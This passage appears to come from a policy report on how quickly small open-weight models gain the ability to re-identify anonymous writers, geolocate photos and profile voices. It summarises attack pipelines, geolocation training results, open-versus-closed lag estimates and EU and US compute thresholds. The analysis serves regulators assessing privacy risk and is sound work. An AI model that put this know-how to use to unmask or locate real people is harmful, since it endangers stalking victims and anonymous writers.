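These open models are not known to be small. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters. It uses only 17 billion per token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold all 400 billion in memory, which takes 200 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Wen and Li give no parameter counts for the other three. An earlier Kimi model, K2, has about a trillion. "Flash" usually means a cheaper and faster model in a family, but such a model can still have far more than 30 billion parameters. Still, the test shows that re-identification no longer depends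 on a closed provider.

### How typical the test subjects are

To score an attack, researchers need to know the right answers, and they mostly know the identities of people who did not hide them. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The 822 interviewees had introduced themselves to the public, and many were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or professors. Someone afraid of being found would probably write less about their job and have fewer web pages to match.

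Re-identification rates were much lower for real interviews. When Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, they confirmed a match for 43, or 3.4%. The low rate is partly due to caution, since they used a smaller closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, and in most cases accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. But much of the gap probably comes from who was interviewed. A freelance artist who describes an ordinary working day, for example, may not reveal enough for anyone to identify them.

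The artificial interviews may also reveal more identifying facts than real people would, because the model that wrote them had a list of facts and instructions to work in as many as it naturally could. Wen and Li had 30 people judge whether interviews were real or synthetic, and the judges did no better than chance. This shows that the interviews sound natural, but not that real people would reveal as much.

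Lermen and colleagues avoid one form of this bias in their Reddit tests by splitting one person's posts into two profiles and matching them again. This works for people who have never given their names. But the two halves come from the same account, so they are likely to resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would.

They accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold for them too, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about other people. Wen and Li's results by occupation can be used to check this. Counting only high-confidence guesses, the models correctly identified an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Of those guesses, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. These figures imply that the models made about six wrong high-confidence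 guesses per 100 interviews in both groups.

So the argument still holds after this check, but it is less reassuring than it seems. The actors were harder to find, but the models made wrong guesses about them at much the same rate, so about half of the resulting names were wrong. A precision of 90% measured on easy targets could fall just as far on people who take care to stay anonymous, even if the attacker is no less careful. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, Wen and Li found that 82% of the answers named a specific wrong person.

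### Re-identification with small models

We found no published test of re-identification on a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Existing results give some idea of which steps would be difficult for a small model.

Extraction is close to the profiling that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already do. Search needs only an embedding model, and many of those are small and free to download. These two stages alone found 26% of the Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, though the test used closed models.

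A small model would probably fall furthest behind a larger one in the reasoning stage, which raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. When Lermen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason less at this stage, recall at 99% precision fell to 36%, but recall at 90% precision hardly changed. If small models behave the same way, they will fall short first when the attacker needs to be almost certain of a match. That would matter more to a state agency matching accounts in bulk than to a stalker who already has a shortlist.

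On the open web, a search engine would help a small model identify people. Even Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason before answering, recognised most people once their names appeared in the search results. Although Maverick is a large model, it identified the interviewee in 43% of the 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash each did so in 97%. A newer small model that reasons might do better than Maverick.

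Writing good search queries could still be an obstacle. When Wen and Li had GPT-5 Mini reason more, the share of interviews for which it retrieved a page naming the person rose from 27% to 43%, so this step depends on the model's ability. A small model can also store fewer facts, so it would probably recognise fewer people without searching. This would matter less for private people, since a large model may know nothing about them either.

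Training could close part of the gap. In their work on defences, Wen and Li fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to mark the passages that reveal a person's identity. Before fine-tuning, 20% of the text it marked matched the choices of a larger model that had seen the attacks. Afterwards, 77% did. An attacker could use the same skill to decide what to search for.

To settle the matter, a regulator could rerun the four-stage attack, replacing the model in one stage at a time with a small open one, to see where accuracy drops and by how much. Lermen and colleagues have not released their code or data because they fear misuse, so the regulator would need their help or a new version of the attack. Wen and Li are keeping their interviews private, but they are designing a hosted test with controlled access, which could let other researchers try small models on the same 822 people.

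## Testing geolocation from photographs

Small models can often name the city where someone took a photograph, and with extra training the best of them are nearly as accurate as some large closed models. They find the exact street much less often, unless they can also search a map.

### How a model locates a picture

Most pictures contain several weak clues to their location. The writing on a sign suggests a language, and road markings, utility poles, buildings and plants each narrow down the region. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that first rates how easy a picture is to locate. Each picture starts at 50 out of 100. A landmark adds 30, plentiful text adds 20, and distinctive architecture or natural features add 15 each, while an indoor scene loses 10. A photo of a shopfront would therefore score much higher than one of a bedroom. The weights are only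 a rule of thumb, based on how people approach the task.

Models probably learn many of these clues from the text that accompanies pictures in their training data. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, on average, a small model trained on pictures with text held more location information internally than a much larger one trained on pictures alone.

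A model with tools can also check its guess. It might zoom in on a shop sign, search the web for the name, and revise its answer if the shop is in another city. Models need training to use the results well. In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photo of a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. An image search pointed clearly to the park, but before this training, a model with 4 billion parameters answered Chicago because it thought the buildings looked more like that city. After training, it accepted the search result, identified the sculpture and confirmed the coordinates with a second search.

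Web search helps a model locate a photograph only if the photograph contains something to search for. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that web search improved answers about streets, where the pictures had plenty of detail. It did not help models name the country in pictures with few clues, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2%.

### How researchers score the error

Researchers test a model on photographs whose locations they know and measure the distance between each guess and the true location. They report the share of guesses that fall within set distances, typically 1 km for street level, 25 km for city level and 750 km for country level.

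A guess accurate to within 1 km leaves a circle of about 3.1 square kilometres to search. In a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, about 31,000 people would live in that circle, so a stalker would have to narrow it down further to find an address.

City accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model names the right city. Some researchers also report the median error, the distance within which half of the guesses fall. The median doesn't show how far off the worst guesses are. If three guesses are off by 1, 2 and 9,000 km, the median error is 2 km and the average is 3,001 km.

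Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. This is reasonable for measuring what a user gets from a model, but it can make a capable model look incapable.

### General-purpose models

In 2025, Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of pictures, without web search. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most accurate model at short distances, with three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-VL. City accuracy is averaged over all four sets.

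| Model | Photos like those on social media, within 1 km | Photos from Flickr, within 1 km | Street scenes, within 100 km | City accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 36% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 31% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 27.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model named the right city almost as often as the model ten times its size. It fell far behind only at identifying the right neighbourhood. The small model would therefore be almost as useful as the large one for sorting strangers by city, but much less useful to a stalker, who needs a more precise location.

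All the models did much worse on the street scenes, even though a guess within 100 km counted as correct. These pictures came from all over the world, including rural areas, and many had no distinctive landmarks. By contrast, about 85% of the social-media pictures contained text.

The figures for the social-media set are probably less precise than they look. The full set has 1,000 pictures, but all 25 models scored a whole-number percentage, which would be very unlikely unless the test used only about 100 of the pictures. With a sample that small, chance could easily explain the gap between 36% and 31%, but not the one between 31% and 9%.

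Some scores are a poor measure of ability. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable answer for 61% of pictures, largely because it refused, compared with 4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored zero on the social-media set because the Gemma models did not give direct predictions, but it usually named the right city and country in McAfee's test of travel photos. A regulator who tried only one way of asking might wrongly conclude that a model cannot locate photographs.

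### GeoVista, a small model trained to search

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVista*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify where photographs were taken, using tools for zooming in and searching the web. In their test, the resulting model, GeoVista-7B, named the right city more often than GPT-5 did.

Wang and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning alone, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a higher reward. The model gave very short answers and tended not to use its tools, so before reinforcement learning they showed it 2,000 examples of how to work. A stronger closed model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-vision, wrote these examples by choosing parts of each picture to enlarge, proposing web searches and explaining its reasoning. They kept examples that reached the wrong answer because they wanted to teach a way of working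 rather than facts about places.

They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 pictures. An answer earned 4 points for the right city, 2 for only the right province or state, 1 for only the right country and 0 otherwise. The model tried each picture several times, and the training compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

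Suppose four attempts earn 4, 2, 1 and 0 points. The average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.48, so their advantages are about 1.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts with positive advantages and less likely to repeat the others.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on GeoBench, their own collection of 1,142 pictures. It has 512 ordinary photos, 512 street panoramas and a smaller number of satellite images.

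| Model | City accuracy | Within 3 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 32.6% | 29.3% | 2,210 km |
| GeoVista-7B | 72.7% | 52.8% | 2.35 km |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 55.1% | 1.86 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 58.1% | 1.67 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 64.5% | 0.80 km |

The original Qwen model had the same tools, so the improvement came from training. The fall in median error makes the improvement look larger than it was. Training raised the share of pictures the model placed roughly right from under half to over half, so the median shifted from one of its bad guesses to one of its good ones.

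Training on the 2,000 examples alone cut the median error to 11 km and raised city accuracy on ordinary photos from 45% to 57%. Reinforcement learning then cut the median error to 2.35 km and raised city accuracy on those photos to 72%. Accuracy on panoramas improved steadily with each doubling of the number of training pictures, so using more than 12,000 would probably improve it further. A training run this small uses far less compute than any legal threshold.

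### How far GeoVista's result holds

GeoBench probably overstates GeoVista's ability, since its pictures came from the same kinds of source as the training pictures. For example, the panoramas in both came from Mapillary, a public collection of street images. GeoVista improved most on panoramas, from 24% to 79%, the only type of picture on which it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 45% on satellite images, compared with 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That weakness would rarely protect a stalking victim, because people post photos taken from the ground.

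Wang and colleagues also removed pictures of famous landmarks and pictures with too few clues, including indoor rooms and close-ups of food. The scores therefore do not measure how well GeoVista would locate a photo taken in someone's bedroom.

GeoVista did worse when other researchers tested it. In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on GeoBench, and only 51% of its guesses were within 25 km, compared with 63% for GPT-5. They asked for coordinates, whereas GeoVista had learnt to name places, and they acknowledge that this mismatch can hurt performance. The effect was probably large, since only 58% of its guesses were within 750 km, although it had named the right country 93% of the time in the original test. GeoVista came within 25 km on 6.5% of the Chinese street pictures that at least two of three larger models had failed to locate.

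*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GeoVista with newer closed models on 2,524 street pictures from places where people had checked in on Foursquare, a location-sharing app. GeoVista placed 39.2% of the pictures within 25 km of where they were taken, GPT-5.5 placed 39.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 57.5%. Within 500 metres, the figures were 1.6%, 5.3% and 11.1%, respectively. On Flickr photos, GeoVista placed 28% within 25 km and GPT-5.5 placed 57%.

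GeoVista therefore matches some large closed models at naming cities in familiar kinds of pictures, but not at locating photographs in general. It also depends on a web search company, which receives the model's queries even if the model runs on a laptop. The company might be able to see that someone was searching for a particular shop or street, though not necessarily why.

### Small models in 2026

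Two newer models remove some of GeoVista's limitations. The REVERSE model has only 4 billion parameters, so it would take up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Li and colleagues first trained it on 4 million pictures with known locations, then on 4,427 examples of how to search, and finally with reinforcement learning. The examples came from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, so no provider can withdraw access to it. GeoVista's developers had used a closed model for this step, and its provider could in principle have done so.

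REVERSE placed 22.5% of about 3,000 Flickr photos within 1 km of their true location and 48.3% within 25 km. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 placed 56.5% of the same collection within 25 km. The two models may be closer at short range, since GPT-5.5 placed 19.2% within 500 metres and 35.4% within 2 km, and its score at 1 km must fall between those figures. But the models were tested in different ways, and REVERSE's training pictures also came largely from Flickr. On a harder set of everyday scenes, REVERSE placed only 27.5% within 25 km.

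Much of REVERSE's ability does not depend on searching. After the first stage of training, it placed 42.5% of the Flickr photos within 25 km of their true locations without using any tools. Li and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters did hardly any better at this stage than one with 4 billion.

In *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Geo-ADAPT-8B, a model that locates photos without searching online. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on four data-centre chips. It placed 45.3% of the Flickr photos within 25 km. On photos from X and an existing benchmark, it named the right city 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison favours Geo-ADAPT, since it had trained on pictures from the same sources and Gemini 2.5 Flash was already an older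 model. But someone could run Geo-ADAPT on a computer with no internet connection, leaving no record with a search company.

Outside tools matter most for finding an exact spot. Ji and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model different tools and measured how often it located Chinese street pictures to within 500 metres. The rate was 1.1% with no tools, 1.5% when the model could zoom in, 1.8% with web search and 16.2% with a map service, which let it look up businesses by name and check what stood nearby. Misleading map results also made some guesses much worse, but reinforcement learning largely fixed this.

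After training, the small model located 57.9% of GeoBench pictures to within 500 metres when it made four attempts per picture and a much larger model chose among them. On its own, with a single attempt, it reached 52.6%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.8%, even with access to Google's search and maps.

The model does not lead on every kind of picture. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on the Foursquare pictures, it placed 9.1% within 500 metres, ahead of GPT-5.5 but behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Flickr photos it placed 7.9% within 500 metres, less than half of GPT-5.5's share. Small models seem to do best on the kinds of pictures and parts of the world they were trained on.

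Large models have regional weaknesses too. In the test by Qian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search placed 65.6% of pictures from YouTube videos, mostly of Europe and America, within 1 km, but only 6.4% of those from the Chinese site Bilibili, mostly of China. People in less familiar places cannot rely on this for protection, because training and map tools can reduce the weakness. The 30-billion-parameter model placed 0.2% of the hard Chinese street pictures within 500 metres before it was trained and given map tools, and 12.3% afterwards.

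Small models without special training still do badly when they have to explore. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, put 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn, zoom and walk along the road. One test used 42 rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where they are. The score falls with distance:

score = 5,000 × e^(−10d ÷ 14,917)

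Here d is the error in kilometres, so a guess that is 100 km off scores about 4,676 points. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8 did best among the models with 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The smallest open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 252 points.

Many of the low scores reflect missing answers rather than bad guesses. Across all the models, 46% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to answer. GPT-5.2 averaged only 524 points in the championship rounds, but 4,324 on another set of locations, counting only those it answered. Training can fix much of this problem. The REVERSE model gave a usable answer for 71% of pictures before training and 99% after.

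Mao and colleagues did not test any of the small models trained for geolocation, so there is no direct comparison between those models and Claude Opus 4.8. Companies have released stronger closed models since these tests, so the gap may have widened again.

### Inferring attributes from images and voice

Photographs and recordings can reveal more than a location. A picture of someone's street may suggest their income, and earlier studies have used models to profile people from images containing such clues. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on more than 22,000 voice clips, mostly from public lectures. The nine models it classes as open-source identified the speaker's gender 93% of the time on average, but income and accent only 26% of the time. The best of them got income right 61% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the models received a transcript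 instead of the recording, so they were mainly using the sound of the voice. The open-source models almost never refused to guess gender, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of the time and always refused to guess weight.

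## Measuring how fast these abilities reach small models

Regulators can prepare for a new ability if the best models have it well before small ones do. How much time they get depends on the lag. For a given test score,

lag = date a small open-weight model first reaches the score − date any model first reached it

GeoVista-7B, a small model that Wang and colleagues published in November 2025, named the right city for 72.7% of the pictures in GeoBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the same pictures, and Google had released an early version of it in March 2025. If that version was as good as the one tested, the lag between large and small models was about eight months. Measured from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which scored 67.1%, the lag was three months. An even older model that nobody tested on GeoBench could make the lag longer than eight months.

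The answer again depends on the measure. GeoVista, the small model, placed slightly fewer pictures within 3 km of their true location than GPT-5 did, so by that measure it had not caught up.

A model's score on a single benchmark also depends on whether its developers trained it for that test. Wang and colleagues gave the same tools to three other open models with 7 billion parameters, and these named the right city for 11% to 31% of the pictures, no better than the Qwen model from which GeoVista started. GeoVista caught up because its developers, who also built the test, trained it on similar pictures. Its lag therefore shows how soon a vendor willing to do that kind of training could have gained the ability, while a stalker who downloads whichever small model is popular would have had to wait longer.

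Researchers can get a steadier figure by using many scores. *How far behind are open models?* sets a threshold at every five percentage points on most of its benchmarks, then compares when the first open model and the first closed model crossed each one. It leaves out thresholds that no open model has crossed yet, which makes the lag look shorter than it is because those thresholds include some of the longest waits.

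### How quickly the required size falls

Puri instead measured how large a model has to be to reach a fixed score. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests covering instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, science and professional knowledge.

For each date, Puri took all the models that beat a given average score and found their 25th-percentile size, meaning the size that a quarter of them do not exceed. He repeated this for scores of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, and fitted an exponential curve to each set of points. The size needed for 35% fell about tenfold in a year. If the fall were perfectly steady, the size after t years would be

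N(t) = N(0) × 10⁻ᵗ

so it would halve about every 3.6 months, and a score that once took 70 billion parameters would take 7 billion a year later. Puri found similar trends on each of the six tests separately. A score of 35% was well short of the best on the leaderboard, which was 52%.

The main weakness is that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. A model trained on very similar questions can score well without being much more useful, and Puri acknowledges that many people suspect this has happened.

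Another problem is that the 25th percentile depends on how many models of each size people upload. Suppose one model with 7 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion beat the score. The 25th percentile is then 70 billion. If people upload twenty fine-tuned copies of the small model, the percentile drops to 7 billion, even though the smallest model that can do the job hasn't changed. Fine-tuned copies are common on Hugging Face, so some of the tenfold fall could come from a change in what people upload.

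The tenfold figure may also be older than it looks. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard closed in February 2025. If Puri used that leaderboard, as seems likely, his "past year" ended almost two years ago. None of the six tests involves inferring anything about a real person. The analysis is good evidence that small models improved quickly in general, but the tenfold figure should not be applied directly to profiling or geolocation.

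### How far behind are open models now?

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis is the most relevant estimate for small models, because it covers only models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. More recent estimates cover open models of any size. They include Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and a comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

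| Estimate | Open models compared | Lag behind the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Any size | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Any size, judged by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Any size | 93 days (177 for the best American one) |

The range in the first row comes from four different measures. The lag was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests and a little over 7 months on each of two knowledge and reasoning tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A longer lag on LM Arena is what one would expect if developers tune small models to published tests, and Epoch AI warns that the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than the lag on tests. Small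 models were catching up on LM Arena too, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of a four-month average lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, the analysts took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They resampled the test results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model had to score higher on the actual results, the average lag would be six months. Both figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies don't always release their strongest closed models.

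Even with a fixed method, the lag changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Most people who want to find where a stranger's photo was taken do not own a computer that could run it.

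The lag can also be short on tests but long in practice. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. But they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay closed providers for.

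No equally careful estimate exists for small models in 2026, but the available comparisons suggest that they have kept up. In April, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that small open models answering without extended reasoning matched the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year earlier. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, came within a point of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In August, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that Qwen3.6's successor, Qwen3.8 27B, had scored a point higher than an open model with 753 billion parameters. These comparisons all use Artificial Analysis's own index, so they share its weaknesses.

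For planning, a regulator could reasonably assume that a general ability will reach small models within about a year. A narrow ability could take less time if someone trains a small model for it.

### What a given score costs

Abilities also spread when they become cheaper to buy. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, the remaining cost is

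0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08

of the original, which is a fall of about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

Both models are closed, so the example shows that a hosted ability got cheaper, but not how quickly it reached people's own computers. The rate also varies by task, with costs falling 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and had slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

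Other researchers get much lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found from more than 21,000 posted prices that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies measure different things. Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option. An attacker can choose it too, so the 13-fold figure is closer to what an attacker would experience.

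But two of Zhu's other findings also apply to attackers. The cost of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. And when Zhu removed the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by two-thirds of its original value on a logarithmic scale. Leaked questions could similarly distort estimates of the lag, since a model trained on the answers will cross a threshold early.

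The simplest attack by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per person in early 2026, so running it on 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000. If the cost fell 13-fold in a year, the same search would cost about $8,000 to $31,000. That would matter much more to a state agency or a profiling business than to a stalker, who could already afford to target one person. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because part of the money pays for web searches.

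### How an ability gets into a small model

Distillation is often the quickest way to pass abilities to a small model. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's version of Qwen2.5 14B scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size and family on answers from its much larger R1, and that model scored 74% four months after Alibaba's release. GeoVista also depended on distillation. Without the 2,000 worked examples from a stronger model, reinforcement learning raised its city accuracy on panoramas to only 49% instead of 79%, and did not improve its accuracy on ordinary photos.

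A strong model can also help a small one without training it. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes using leading closed models to improve the software around a model on someone's own device. The closed models read records of failures and propose changes. Afterwards, the local system makes no calls to them. A closed model's provider that monitors its users might notice the set-up work, but it would see none of the later searches for people.

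Narrow fine-tuning gives up breadth for skill at one task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers relation extraction, the task of picking out facts such as who works for whom from a text. After fine-tuning, models with under a billion parameters rivalled leading models that had received no examples of the task. One of the small models has 360 million parameters, takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes and needs about 120 milliseconds per extraction on an ordinary processor, so a single home computer could do about 720,000 extractions a day. The comparison is a little unfair to the large models, which might have done better with some examples, but a profiling business would only need the small model to be good enough.

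Better training data lets developers build more capable models with the same number of parameters. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style material written by GPT-3.5 and matched models about twice their size. He suggests that progress in large models may make small models easier to build, but warns that unknown limits could stop models of a given ability from getting any smaller.

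Compression can let people run quite large models on their own computers. A programmer rounded most of DeepSeek V4 Flash so heavily that its 284 billion parameters fit into 80.8 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits each. The compressed version runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, so an individual with an expensive laptop can now run it privately. DeepSeek V4 Flash is far too large to count as a small model, but it is one of the models that identified some of the interviewees in Wen and Li's test without searching the web. The heavy rounding may have made the compressed version less accurate.

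Memory limits how much text such a computer can process as well as how large a model it can hold. Epoch AI allows 6.6 gigabytes for about 8,000 tokens of working text, but says that reasoning models, which can write 20,000 tokens before they answer, may need 15 gigabytes. On those assumptions, setting aside 15 gigabytes would reduce the largest model that fits on a 32-gigabyte gaming card from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Someone who wants a model to reason at length over years of posts may therefore have to use a smaller one.

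Tools can replace knowledge that a model would otherwise have to store. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that WideSeek-R1-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, found information about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. In geolocation, a map service helped a small model far more than web search did.

### What does not shrink with the model

One reason to expect these abilities to reach small models only partially is that small models store fewer facts. *Beyond Scaling* is optimistic about small models but accepts that a substantial gap remains on tasks that need deep knowledge of the world. Tunguz says informally that a large model can go straight to a stored answer, while a small one has to work its way there. Reasoning can help a model work out that a writer probably lives in a port city, but it can't supply the name of the only marine engineer there who breeds whippets unless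 that name is in the model's parameters or somewhere it can look.

A search engine can supply the name, but the company that runs it can charge for queries, close accounts and keep records. Wang and colleagues tried only one setting for GeoVista's rewards because training was expensive, partly due to search fees. But a stalker who needs twenty searches would hardly notice the cost, so for an individual the main obstacle is the record the searches leave.

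Personal databases are harder to replace. The main attack by Lermen and colleagues needed a large collection of posts and a set of LinkedIn profiles, and downloading a model provides neither. A state agency has official records and a profiling business has its customers' files, so the lack of data mostly holds back outsiders, who would have to collect it or buy it from a broker.

These limits slow re-identification the most, because an attacker needs facts about one particular person and a small model is unlikely to have stored them. Geolocation depends more on general knowledge. A small model can learn enough of it to name a city, but usually needs a map service to find the street.

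Profiling is affected least, because most of the evidence is in the text and the rest is common knowledge. Even so, the lag can be long if the attacker needs high accuracy. GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly guessed 73.7% of the attributes in the synthetic comments by Staab and colleagues. The best small model that Yan and colleagues later tested on those comments, released in September 2024, guessed 57.5%. These small models were therefore at least 18 months behind GPT-4's score, though the two groups graded the answers separately and nobody had fine-tuned the small models for the task. A profiling business that needed only 57% accuracy could already have used the September 2024 model.

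The need for a large store of facts or a search engine does not limit every kind of re-identification. An employer trying to find out which member of staff wrote an anonymous complaint, for example, already has the list of candidates and samples of their writing, so the model only has to compare texts.

To find out how much these limits matter, researchers would need to run the same private re-identification test on models released over several years, both small open ones and the best of any kind. They should test each model with no tools, then with a search engine, and then with both a search engine and a database of candidates. The search engine should use a frozen copy of the web, so that later models don't benefit from pages that earlier ones could not have found. The small models should include versions fine-tuned for the task, since an attacker could make one.

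Researchers could then calculate the lag separately for each set of tools. If small models trail by years without tools but by only months with search, then search companies' control over access is the main barrier to identifying most people with a downloaded model. If the lag remains long even with search, model size still offers some protection. If the lag is short even without tools, neither model size nor control over search offers much protection.

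## Checking which models a compute threshold covers

The small models in the earlier tests were almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The American thresholds are ten times higher. Even for a model above these thresholds, no law clearly requires the developer to test whether it can re-identify or profile people.

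### The thresholds and their duties

The AI Act itself contains the 10²⁵ threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU kept this threshold when it amended the Act in July 2026. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

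The EU's lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act sets duties for all "general-purpose" models but gives no numerical threshold for identifying them. The guidelines suggest counting a model if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

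California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments have made it similar to California's law.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Harms it names | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, systemic risk** | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Fully covered |
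| **EU, general-purpose** | More than 10²³ operations (indicative) | Write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data, appoint an EU representative if based abroad | None in particular | Only the copyright policy and the summary, if the licence is open enough |
| **California, SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers; large developers also publish a safety framework | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | No exemption |
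| **New York, RAISE Act** | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage | No exemption |

To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. Meta's Llama licences fail this test because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which should pass. The EU grants the exemption partly because publishing the weights makes a model more transparent. But publication also worries a privacy regulator, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

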